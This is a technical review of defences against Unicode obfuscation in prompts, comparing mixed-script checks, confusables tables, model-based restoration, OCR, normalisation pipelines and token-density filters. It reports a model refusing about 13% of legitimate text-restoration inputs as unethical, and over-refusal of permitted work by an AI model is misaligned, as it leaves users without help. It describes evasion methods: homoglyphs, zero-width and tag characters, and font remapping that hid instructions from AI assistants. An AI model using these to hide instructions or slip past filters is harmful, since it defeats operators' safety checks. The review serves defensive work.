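Mixed-script detection flags a word if no single script includes all its characters. It does not need a list of words, because Unicode records the script or scripts in which people use each character. In the altered "send", three letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic, so the detector flags the word.

The test fails when someone replaces every letter. Hadley and Pournader give the example of "scope" written as U+0455, U+0441, U+043E, U+0440 and U+0435. All five letters are Cyrillic, so the word counts as single-script and passes. The skeleton comparison still catches it, because the prototypes of the five letters are s, c, o, p and e.

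The test treats characters that belong to no particular script, such as digits, punctuation and some symbols, as compatible with every script. This creates another gap, because these characters include the mathematical letters that people use as decorative text.

| Word as stored | Mixed-script? | Same skeleton as the ordinary word? |
|---|---|---|
| "send" with a Cyrillic e | Yes | Yes |
| "scope" in five Cyrillic letters | No | Yes |
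| "Circle" with the digit 1 for the l | No | Yes |
| "Circle" with mathematical letters after the C | No | Yes |
| "send" with a zero-width space | No | Yes |

The skeleton does better in every row after the first, but only if "scope", "Circle" and "send" are on the developer's list. The mixed-script test can flag an altered word that isn't on the list.

Some languages normally mix scripts. Japanese, for example, combines Chinese characters with two scripts of its own, and the test makes an exception for this and similar cases. The standard also defines six restriction levels that let an operator choose how much mixing to accept. Each level also accepts everything the levels above it in the table accept.

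| Restriction level | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-only | Basic English letters, digits and punctuation | "send" |
| 2. Single script | Any one script | "scope" in Cyrillic letters |
| 3. Highly restrictive | Latin letters with Japanese, Korean or Chinese writing | The Japanese word for T-shirt, which begins with a Latin T |
| 4. Moderately restrictive | Latin letters with one other common script, except Greek and Cyrillic | A Latin brand name joined to a Thai word |
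| 5. Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | "send" with a Cyrillic e; "Toys-Я-Us" |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters that the Consortium advises against in names | "send" with a zero-width space; mathematical letters |

Level 4 does not allow Latin to be mixed with Greek or Cyrillic, which share many letter shapes with it. An operator who accepts levels 1 to 4 would stop the altered "send" but still let Thai and Hindi speakers use Latin letters alongside their own scripts. The fully Cyrillic "scope" would pass at level 2 because it uses only one script.

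The standard has a separate check for stacked accents. Hadley and Pournader suggest forbidding more than four combining marks in a row, or the same mark twice in a row.

### Why prose is harder than domain names

The Consortium designed these tools for identifiers, which are strings that name one particular thing, such as a domain, a user or a variable in a program. Identifiers are short, and if a registrar rejects one, its owner can appeal or choose another. Hadley and Pournader point out that restrictions on identifiers do not affect the use of the same characters in ordinary documents. They recommend using the data as one of several factors in deciding whether to warn a user. They also firmly advise against using the table to rewrite text, which matters for the cleaning methods in the next section.

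Ordinary prose mixes scripts for many innocent reasons. Chemists write "β-carotene" and physicists write "Δt", both of which combine Greek and Latin letters. Russian speakers attach Russian words to English abbreviations, as in "IT-компания" (IT company). Programmers use Greek letters as variable names, and translation requests to chatbots are likely to contain two scripts in one sentence.

A developer can apply the mixed-script test to each word or to the whole message. The results differ considerably:

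| Message | Checked word by word | Checked as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| English, "send" with a Cyrillic e | Flagged | Flagged |
| English, "scope" entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes | Passed (miss) | Flagged |
| English, quoting a real Russian word | Passed | Flagged (false alarm) |
| English, containing "Δt" | Flagged (false alarm) | Flagged (false alarm) |
| Entirely Russian | Passed | Passed |

For a chatbot that people use in several languages, the word-by-word check is better because the other check would flag nearly every request for a translation between English and Russian. The main weakness of the word-by-word check is that it misses look-alike words written entirely in Cyrillic. Hadley and Pournader face the same problem with domain names and suggest looking at the context. A Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable before a Cyrillic ending such as .рф but suspicious before .com.

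In prose, the neighbouring words could provide that context. If a message is mostly English, a program can compute the skeleton of each Cyrillic word and look it up in an English dictionary. This would flag "scope" written in Cyrillic letters but not most real Russian words. A few would still cause false alarms, such as "сор" (litter), which looks exactly like the English word "cop". The standard gives no error rates for its procedures, and no published test seems to compare word-by-word with whole-message checks on real prompts.

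### Restoring the word from its context

A person who sees "s?nd me the file" can fill in the missing letter without a table of look-alikes. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) tests whether language models can do the same. It argues against fixed tables because writers keep finding new homoglyphs. In a collection of offensive tweets, previously unseen ones appeared every year from 2009 to 2022.

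They wrote out the ordinary spelling of every altered word in 1,000 of those tweets, which gave 2,433 altered forms of 982 words. They then put these forms into tweets from another collection, so they knew the original wording. After setting some aside to develop their prompts, they had 28,746 tweets for testing. They also tested on 700 real tweets that people had restored by hand.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two fairly small models from 2024, each used two methods to restore the text. In the "direct" method, the model chose which characters to replace with Latin letters. In the "indirect" method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model filled the blanks from context. The scores below measure how similar the output is to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match.

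| Method | 28,746 tweets with inserted homoglyphs | 700 real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode (general conversion to ASCII) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| cyrtranslit (Cyrillic to Latin) | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| NFC (standard normalisation) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
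| NFKD (normalisation of compatibility variants) | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that the results on real tweets agree with the other results. That is true of GPT-4o-mini's direct method, which came first in both sets. But Llama did worse on the real tweets than two conventional conversion tools, so the advantage over such tools depends on the model. The two standard normalisation forms had essentially no effect, because Unicode does not define Cyrillic letters as variants of Latin ones. The comparison left out the confusables table, the most obvious alternative.

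The indirect method also gave the model only blanks for 172 of the altered forms, because every letter in them was a homoglyph. A test for mixed scripts within each word would have missed any of these forms that used only one script.

Restoring altered text helped four existing hate-speech classifiers catch more hateful tweets. On the 700 real tweets, they missed 43%, 56%, 73% and 84% of the hateful ones. After GPT-4o-mini restored the text directly, they missed 17%, 16%, 51% and 25%, almost the same as with text restored by hand. Precision also rose for all four, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more tweets. Training the classifiers on altered tweets also helped, though they still did somewhat better when GPT-4o-mini had restored the tweets first.

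The tweets were in English, and most of the homoglyphs were Cyrillic. Cooper and colleagues did not measure what happens to harmless text in other scripts, and a model instructed to replace every non-Latin character could garble a Russian name or a Greek formula. The model also receives the attacker's text before anything has checked it, so it could itself be a target for prompt injection.

### What phishing emails add

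Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, used emails that criminals had sent. They collected 262,258 reports of Bitcoin scams that people had posted on a website between 2017 and 2022. Filtering left 26,591 English sentences with visually altered words and 298,989 without. They restored the altered sentences by hand, and altered the ordinary ones with Viper, a program that replaces letters according to a set probability.

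They compared five ways of restoring the text. The table lookup used SimChar DB, an automatically collected list of look-alikes, rather than the Consortium's table. The context-aware model was Character BERT, a small language model that processes single characters instead of longer tokens. They trained it on part of the same data.

| Method | Real phishing text | Artificial alterations | Both together |
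|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | 55.2% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Optical character recognition, one character at a time | 65.3% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| Character BERT | 99.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

The headline accuracy of about 96% comes from the combined set, in which 92% of the sentences were altered artificially. On real phishing text alone, the table's accuracy is 55% and the model's is 99.8%. These percentages count every word in a sentence, including unaltered ones, so the table restored fewer than 55% of the altered words.

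The table did badly partly because it lacked many of the characters in the emails. A larger table would help, but it would still map each character to only one letter, and the same character can stand for different letters in different words. The artificial alterations were harder for every method than the real ones, so a developer who tests only on artificial alterations may underestimate how well a detector handles existing scams.

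Character BERT would probably do worse on new attacks than its result on real text suggests. Scam emails tend to repeat the same wording, and Lee and colleagues split their sentences at random, so the test set probably contained sentences very similar to those in the training set. When trained on only 1% of the data, the model got 97% of words right on real text but 53% on artificial alterations. This suggests that the real emails contain a small number of recurring tricks, which a model can learn from few examples. The model also made mistakes that a human reader would not, such as restoring an accented spelling of "Bitcoin" as "rktcoin".

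GPT-4o mini scored poorly despite its success in the Twitter study, partly because the scoring required each word to be in the right position and the model sometimes dropped or rearranged words. On a measure that ignores word order, it scored 90% on real phishing text, slightly above the spell checker. It also refused to process about 13% of the combined set because the content was unethical. Operators who use a general-purpose model to restore suspicious prompts can expect some refusals too, since such models are trained to reject the prompts that matter most.

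### Reading the picture instead of the code points

Optical character recognition (OCR), the technology that turns a scanned page into text, lets a detector work from what a person would see. A program draws the stored text as an image, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the original. If the stored word is "send" with a Cyrillic e, an OCR program set to English returns four Latin letters, and the comparison shows a difference in the second position. Invisible characters don't appear in the image, so the comparison reveals them too. The method also catches "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, and it needs no table of look-alikes.

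OCR can also raise false alarms. If set to English, it would turn the Russian word "сор" into "cop", just as the skeleton does. It also misreads some ordinary text, so the detector has to tolerate a few differences, and an attacker who alters only one word may stay below the threshold. Drawing and reading every message also takes far more computation than looking up code points.

The idea became prominent after *Bad Characters* (Boucher et al., 2021) showed that changes people can hardly see mislead language software, including models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. A revised version in December 2021 added an evaluation of defences, and OCR became the main defence that researchers proposed against such attacks.

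OCR did less well in later tests. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and combines its most successful attempts, to find accents that substantially reduced OCR's accuracy but left the text readable to people. In the phishing study, OCR restored only 65% of words in real text and had particular trouble with accents. It read an altered "started" as "stqrtad". But Lee and colleagues gave the OCR program one character at a time, without the rest of the word, so their result is a poor guide to how well a system that reads whole lines would do. Recent chatbots seem to read more reliably, since fonts designed to confuse OCR had little effect in tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. No published test seems to measure how often a modern system of this kind would flag harmless prompts.

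### When the font changes the text

All the methods that start from code points depend on each stored letter being displayed in roughly its usual shape. A web page or a PDF can break this assumption by supplying its own font. A font file contains a table that links each code point to a shape, and the font's maker can link the code point for "a" to the shape of any other letter. The text can then look completely different on the page even though the stored version contains only ordinary English letters, with no homoglyphs, invisible characters or mixed scripts.

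LayerX, a company that sells browser security, demonstrated this in December 2025 with a web page. The stored text was mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game, plus some apparent gibberish. The page's font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions that would have led visitors to give an attacker control of their computer, while the fan fiction was practically invisible. LayerX asked eleven AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe. All of them missed the instructions and said the page was safe.

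Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) describes the page as a proof of concept. LayerX's claim that the trick can compromise every AI system goes well beyond its test, which used one page and assistants that read a page's source without displaying it. The companies that received LayerX's report disagreed about whether the trick was a security flaw. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fixed the problem. Google first gave it high priority and then closed it, and five others rejected it, mostly because the attack depends on persuading a person to run commands. The attack does depend on that, but the person in LayerX's scenario had asked the assistant for the very warning it failed to give.

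The LayerX page uses a font to deceive a person while their assistant detects nothing wrong. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, instead used a font to hide an instruction to the model. The instruction was in the stored text, but the font displayed it as something harmless, such as a copyright notice. A detector that reads the stored text has a good chance of catching this instruction because it is written in plain letters. It would have much less chance with the LayerX page, where the dangerous part is gibberish without the font.

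OCR can expose both tricks, but only if the program draws the text with the document's own font. If it uses a standard font, as in the basic method above, the image matches the stored text and the tricks go undetected. LayerX recommends displaying the page in full to compare the visible text with the stored text, and inspecting the font file for letters linked to the wrong shapes. An assistant that can do neither should not tell the user that a page is safe. These checks need the original document, because extracted text does not include the font.

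## Does cleaning the text first solve the problem?

A detector can first undo any Unicode alterations and then check the cleaned text with an ordinary keyword filter or classifier. Cleaning is fast and works well on the characters its rules cover, but it changes harmless text and deletes the evidence that anybody altered the message.

### The three steps and their order

A typical cleaner removes invisible characters, applies NFKC, and replaces look-alike letters with the letters they resemble. This is similar to the skeleton function, but the output goes to a classifier and often also to the model, so mistakes matter more.

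NFKC replaces characters with the equivalents listed for them in the Unicode standard. For example, it replaces the ligature ﬁ with f followed by i, and a full-width g with an ordinary g. It also puts accents in a fixed order and joins letters and accents into single characters where Unicode has one. It leaves every other character alone. The standard lists no Latin equivalents for Cyrillic letters, however similar they look, and no equivalent at all for the zero-width space.

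Suppose the word "garden" arrives with a full-width g, a Cyrillic letter in place of the a, and a zero-width space after the d:

| Stage | Code points | Change repaired |
|---|---|---|
| As received | U+FF47, U+0430, U+0072, U+0064, U+200B, U+0065, U+006E | None |
| Invisible characters removed | U+FF47, U+0430, U+0072, U+0064, U+0065, U+006E | Zero-width space |
| NFKC applied | U+0067, U+0430, U+0072, U+0064, U+0065, U+006E | Full-width g |
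| Look-alikes mapped | U+0067, U+0061, U+0072, U+0064, U+0065, U+006E | Cyrillic letter |

NFKC alone would repair only the g. The Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space would remain, and a search for "garden" would still fail.

The order of the steps doesn't affect this word, but it does affect others. If a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFKC can't join the two, so the cleaner should delete invisible characters first. It also helps to run NFKC before the look-alike table. NFKC turns a mathematical bold alpha into an ordinary Greek alpha, which even a small table can map to a. It also turns the old long s (ſ) into s, whereas the Unicode Consortium's confusables table turns it into f. This is one of the 31 disagreements that paultendo counts in his post.

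Published cleaners don't all follow this order, and some have gaps. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, removes nine direction controls and the five best-known zero-width characters, but not tag characters or variation selectors. Its last step inserts a zero-width character to stop untrusted text from closing a quoted block of code. A code-point rule that runs after this cleaner could flag that inserted character.

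### Evidence from detectors of AI-written text

Most of the published measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Spotting malicious prompts is a different task, but people use the same homoglyphs and zero-width characters to evade these detectors. Measurements of how well a cleaner restores the original text apply to prompts too, because restoration doesn't depend on the task. The detectors' error rates are a much weaker guide to how well malicious prompts can be detected.

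Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested NFKC and a look-alike table separately. They replaced about 60 letters in each machine-written text with look-alikes, after which their detector mistook 41% of the texts for human writing. NFKC left this figure at 41%, while a table of common look-alikes reduced it to 2%. They tested only one detector, on English text, and at the same threshold it labelled 76% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. The comparison is still informative because NFKC has no rule for these letters, whichever detector is used.

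In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of machine-written text. They altered human texts as well as machine-written ones, because harmless text can also pick up invisible characters. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. One detector, which scores how predictable a text's tokens are, flagged 98.5% of the human texts after zero-width characters were inserted and 1.0% after the texts were cleaned. Two trained classifiers flagged almost none of the altered texts, whether human or machine-written, and cleaning restored their usual detection rates.

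The cleaner exactly restored 97% of the texts containing zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original. It exactly restored only 31% of the texts containing homoglyphs, because its homoglyph table lacked one Cyrillic letter that looks like a capital I. The cleaned texts were still very similar to the originals, and the detectors regained between 86% and 104% of their usual detection rates.

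This table had only 47 pairs, which Shill and Nandi had matched to the homoglyphs in RAID, one of their two text collections. They also tried the Consortium's full confusables table, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters.

| Collection | Look-alike table | Altered characters replaced | Unaltered documents rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full table | 99.9% | 15.3% |
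| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full table | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The full table replaced more characters, but Shill and Nandi conclude that it is worse. Their explanation is that it maps many different characters to the same letter, which is sometimes the wrong one. For example, it turns a look-alike of capital I into a lower-case l, so "In" becomes "ln". The replacement figures therefore seem to include some wrong letters. Shill and Nandi don't test their explanation separately.

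The results are also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In the homoglyph test on RAID, the full table led to lower detection rates than the small one for four of the nine detectors, the same rates for two and slightly higher rates for three. Its clearer disadvantage is false alarms, since four detectors flagged more unaltered human texts after cleaning with the full table and none did with the small one. But the version with the full table apparently also collapsed repeated spaces. Adding that step to the small table raised false alarms in one of the same four detectors, so the full table itself may explain the increase in only three.

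The small table did well on RAID because its pairs matched the alterations there, but it missed more than a third of the altered characters on DetectRL. The operator of a prompt detector can't just copy this table, because they don't know in advance which homoglyphs an attacker will choose.

Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, measured what the alterations do to the tokens. Texts with homoglyphs had 489 tokens on average before cleaning and 327 after it, and texts with zero-width spaces had 506 and 279. An existing detector called Binoculars, which also depends on how predictable the tokens are, had great difficulty with the longer versions:

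| Machine-written texts | Caught without cleaning | Caught after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| With homoglyphs | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| With zero-width spaces | 2.0% | 62.0% |

Cleaning did not bring the altered texts up to 75.5%, but this doesn't show that the cleaner left damage behind. The three groups contain different texts, and the percentages correspond to only about 50 texts in each. The evidence on false alarms is stronger. The detector flagged 7 of 7,521 human documents both with and without cleaning. Cui and colleagues also altered 1,000 human documents and found that cleaning prevented false alarms caused by zero-width spaces.

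A larger test, on 672,000 texts, gave similar results. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found that without cleaning, one version of their detector caught 11% of texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. That version was trained only on cleaned text, which contained none of these alterations. The paper reports that cleaning raised both figures to 97%, though its main results table suggests about 95% for this version and 97% for another.

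Both studies also found that cleaning made almost no difference to other kinds of attack. Binoculars detected only 14.5% of texts in which a program had swapped words for synonyms, with or without cleaning. Cleaning also doesn't change a malicious prompt written in ordinary letters, so the classifier still has to recognise it from its meaning.

### Evidence from moderation and prompt injection

Results from tasks closer to prompt detection are scarcer. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish moderation classifier that makes five predictions about each text: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 harmful requests, many worded like jailbreaks, in six ways and counted how many predictions changed. They then repeated the test, cleaning the text before classifying it.

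| Alteration | Predictions changed, no cleaning | Predictions changed, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols in place of letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inserted into words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Górski and colleagues warn that their test is a "partly closed loop" because the cleaner reverses changes they had made themselves. The test therefore doesn't show how the cleaner would cope with an attacker who adapts to it. They had also trained the classifier on homoglyphs, which may be why homoglyphs changed so few of its predictions even before cleaning. All 520 requests were harmful, so the test can't show whether cleaning causes false alarms.

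*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tests prompt injection directly, in systems that retrieve web pages and use them to answer questions. Normalisation mainly reduced the success of zero-width attacks and added less than 0.5% to the processing time. Removing suspicious HTML and Markdown, the codes that format a web page, helped more overall, and combining all the defences helped most. This ranking stayed the same when the testers adapted their prompts to the defences, although the attacks then succeeded more often. NFKC alone doesn't remove zero-width characters, although the paper gives it as its example of a normalisation that does, so the tested system presumably deleted them in a separate step. A developer who used only NFKC would get much less protection.

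### What does cleaning damage?

A cleaner can change the meaning of text that nobody has tampered with:

| Before cleaning | After cleaning | Step responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ (one hundred thousand) | 105 | NFKC |
| 1½ cups | 11⁄2 cups | NFKC |
| Москва (Moscow) | Mocквa, with four Latin and two Cyrillic letters | 47-pair look-alike table |
| sąd (Polish for "court") | sad (Polish for "orchard") | Removal of accents |

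The Russian example is a particular problem because the cleaner turns an ordinary word into one that a mixed-script test would flag. The same happens to names in Cyrillic or Greek. Hadley and Pournader's advice against using the confusables table to rewrite text is therefore sound for any service with Russian or Greek users. Deleting every invisible character also damages legitimate text, including Persian spelling and flag emojis.

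Mady and colleagues strip accents, so that é becomes e, which also removes stacked marks, but Górski and colleagues deliberately keep accents, partly because nobody can reliably restore them once they are gone. All the AI-text results above come from English, where accents are rare, and Mady and colleagues say their results don't show whether the method works for non-Latin scripts.

Sometimes the unusual character is what the user is asking about. If somebody asks an assistant whether a link with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one is genuine, the cleaner turns the fake address into the real one, and the assistant may then say the link is safe. A programmer may ask why two variable names that look identical don't match. Cleaning makes them match, so the assistant has no error to find.

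A cleaner can skip web addresses, code and numbers. Cui and colleagues tried this and found that it changed neither the detection rate nor the number of false positives. But they tested English articles, reviews and forum posts, which probably contain less code than requests to a chatbot. Attackers can also put altered text in the parts the cleaner skips. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* reports that normalisation can miss look-alike characters inside code blocks for this reason.

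Another way to limit the damage is to map look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. This would still repair "garden" and leave "Москва" unchanged, but it would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

### Keeping the original as evidence

After cleaning, nobody can tell the altered "garden" from one that a user typed normally.

The altered characters can also help a classifier. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, a classifier trained on uncleaned text caught 82.8% of machine-written texts before cleaning but only 77.8% after. Perhaps it had learned to treat the altered characters as a sign of machine writing.

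The solution is to keep the original text and check both it and the cleaned version. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends raising an alert when the original contains control or format characters that normalisation removed, and logging every code point that the cleaner dropped or replaced. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that applies 93 search patterns to four versions of each input: the original, a normalised one, one with repeated characters shortened, and one in lower case. Because the filter searches the original too, cleaning can't make it miss a match there, but each extra version gives harmless text another chance to match a pattern.

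A program can learn more by comparing the scores of the original and cleaned versions, along with the number of changes between them:

| Original scored as | Cleaned version scored as | Changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Few or none | An attack in ordinary letters |
| Benign | Malicious | Few | A disguised or broken-up keyword |
| Malicious | Benign | Many | A hidden instruction that the cleaner deleted, or a false alarm caused by odd characters |
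| Benign | Benign | Many | A hidden message that the classifier couldn't read, or badly copied text |

The last row shows why comparing scores isn't enough. A recipe with an instruction in tag characters may get a low score both times, because the classifier can't interpret the tag characters in the original and the cleaned version doesn't contain them. The number of deleted characters reveals that the message is there. The program can then decode the tag characters and score the decoded text as a third version.

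One simple measure of the difference is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. For "garden" it is three. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to detect AI-written text from the original text, the edit distance and other comparisons, such as how many words the two versions share and how similar their meanings are. The classifier learns how much weight to give each comparison.

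Their system caught 82.6% of machine-written texts under the hardest attacks, at a false positive rate of 1%. When they instead trained a classifier on altered texts, it caught 48.8%. But these attacks rewrote whole sentences, so the results are weak evidence of how much cleaning helps against hidden characters. The test set also had only about 109 unaltered human texts, so a 1% false positive rate means that one of them was wrongly flagged.

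For prompts, the kind of change matters more than the total. Two hundred deleted tag characters are a strong warning sign, but a cleaner can make just as many changes to harmless text by straightening curly quotation marks. A cleaner that maps every Cyrillic look-alike will also report a large difference for any Russian message. The program should therefore count the changes from each step separately and ignore legitimate ones, such as those in flag emojis or words written in a single script. None of these studies reports how large a difference indicates a malicious prompt, so an operator would have to set that threshold using harmless text from their own users.

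### Why the model must receive the approved text

A detector's approval applies only to the text it checked. If the detector approves a cleaned recipe but the application sends the original to the model, the model receives the instruction in tag characters that the cleaner had deleted. This can happen even when the cleaner and the detector both work correctly.

The reverse mistake, as in the SANS Internet Storm Center's database example, is just as serious. If the detector checks the original text and the application cleans it afterwards, a forbidden word in full-width letters can pass a keyword filter and then reach the model in ordinary letters.

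It is safest to clean the text once, store the result, and send that same string to both the detector and the model. Later software can still change the string. For example, some tokenizers apply NFKC themselves, so two programs can receive the same string but process different characters. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing whether the tokenizers of the safety system and the main model treat zero-width characters, direction controls and look-alikes the same way.

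Sending the cleaned text to the model also passes on any damage, such as "105" in place of 10⁵. An application can reduce this problem with two levels of cleaning. It first deletes only the invisible characters that have no legitimate use, and gives the result to both the detector and the model. It then applies NFKC and look-alike mapping to a second copy, which only the detector receives. Numbers, accents and Russian names therefore reach the model intact. This is less strict than sending the heavily cleaned text, because homoglyphs also reach the model. An attack can succeed if the model interprets a disguised word correctly but the mapping failed to restore it in the second copy.

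## Can unusual token patterns reveal hidden text?

A cleaner repairs only the characters its rules cover. But many alterations make the tokenizer split the text into more and shorter tokens, which a detector can measure without a list of suspicious characters. This takes almost no extra computation, since the application has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

### Why unfamiliar text takes more tokens

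Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and searches a large collection of documents for the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. It joins that pair into a new unit and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 tokens or more. For example, it might join t and h first, and later th and e. Common words therefore get their own tokens, while rare strings remain split into several tokens.

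What counts as common depends on the documents the developer used. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to have its own token if those documents were ordinary web pages than if they were carefully edited text.

Many Unicode characters are too rare to get their own token. *chatgpt tokens and unicode* (2025), a blog post, counts 100,256 tokens in the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 155,063 Unicode characters, so at least a third of the characters cannot have their own token. The tokenizer represents these as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, a basic English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, a zero-width space three and a tag character four. Another post, *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding*, gives the example of Sidetic, a language that died out over 2,000 years ago, whose letters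 take four tokens each.

The simplest measure of this fragmentation is the average number of characters per token. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) ran 24 tokenizers on English Wikipedia articles and got averages between 4.3 and 5.2.

### The Broken-Token study

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a detector that flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token is below a threshold. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. A Caesar cipher then replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. The passage is still 613 characters long, but the tokenizer now cuts it into 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The detector's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so it flags only the encoded version.

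For the full test, they took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: the Caesar cipher, reversed text, leetspeak (digits in place of similar-looking letters), binary code, and Base64, a standard way to write data in letters and digits. They calculated the averages with four tokenizers. The last column below is not in the paper.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four encodings | Implied false positive rate |
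|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | About 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | About 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | About 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | About 1.2% |

The false positive rates follow from the accuracy figures. Each figure comes from a test on the same plain prompts and an equal number of encoded ones. Accuracy was exactly the same for four very different encodings, so the errors were probably the same plain prompts being flagged each time. Since plain prompts make up half of each test, an error rate of 0.4% means that the detector flagged about 0.8% of them. Accuracy was slightly lower on reversed text because the detector also missed a few of the encoded prompts.

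Zychlinski and Kainan apparently chose the thresholds and measured the accuracy on the same prompts, since they mention no separate test set. This probably inflates the results only slightly, because they fitted one number per tokenizer to about 120,000 prompts. A bigger risk is that an operator's users write different kinds of text. For example, Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, set thresholds for several other warning signals so that each would flag 5% of harmless inputs, but the signals flagged between 8% and 18% of them on an unfamiliar task and in other languages.

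The encoded prompts were also ordinary prompts rather than attacks, so the test measures how well the detector recognises encoded text. A user who pastes a harmless Base64 string and asks what it contains would trigger the detector too.

### Would it catch Unicode alterations?

The five encodings produce text made of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. The study did not test homoglyphs, invisible characters or full-width letters, so its 99% accuracy says nothing direct about them. The word "send" gives an idea of what should happen:

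| Version of "send" | Characters | Tokens (illustrative) | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Cyrillic letter in place of the e | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Zero-width space that has its own token | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Zero-width space split into three bytes | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Zero-width space that the tokenizer deletes | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |

A homoglyph raises the number of tokens without changing the length, so the average drops sharply. An inserted character also adds to the length. If it has its own token, the average drops less than with a homoglyph, and if the tokenizer deletes it, the average rises. Some vocabularies contain such tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents a replacement for GPT-4o's tokenizer, reports an audit that found 18 tokens containing zero-width or direction characters. A developer can reduce the problem by counting only visible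 characters, which would lower the last three averages to 1.3, 0.8 and 4.0.

The number of tokens each inserted character takes up matters even more for a long hidden message. Adding 100 tag characters to the King passage at four tokens each lowers the average from 4.79 characters per token to 1.35, far below the threshold. If each tag character takes only one token, the average falls only to 3.13, and the detector does not flag the message.

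Khan and P's main experiment provides some evidence on real tokens. They altered texts in 16 ways and gave them to small models that choose one of several labelled options. The more an alteration increased the number of tokens, the more correct answers the models lost, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for one model (1 would be a perfect match). That model lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space followed every character, and 57% when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced every possible letter. It lost 5.7% when only a tenth of the letters were replaced, and 2.6% when the text contained a right-to-left override.

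Heavy alterations therefore change the token count noticeably, but a right-to-left override barely changes it. Khan and P did not calculate characters per token or test a filter based on it.

In Cui and colleagues' study, homoglyphs raised token counts by about half. The same increase would reduce the King passage from 4.79 to about 3.2 characters per token, still above the threshold of 2.92. This estimate is rough because the tokenizers may have differed, but it suggests that a threshold tuned to ciphers could miss English text with a moderate number of homoglyphs.

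### Which harmless texts have a low average?

The threshold relies on ordinary text looking like English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the method became much worse at separating plain from encoded prompts when they added Chinese and Arabic. A Chinese character often represents a whole word or syllable, so a two-character token may carry as much meaning as a long English one. Chiu reports fewer than one character per token for Chinese with most tokenizers. The exceptions are Gemma 2 (2.2), BLOOM (2.6) and Qwen2.5 (2.8).

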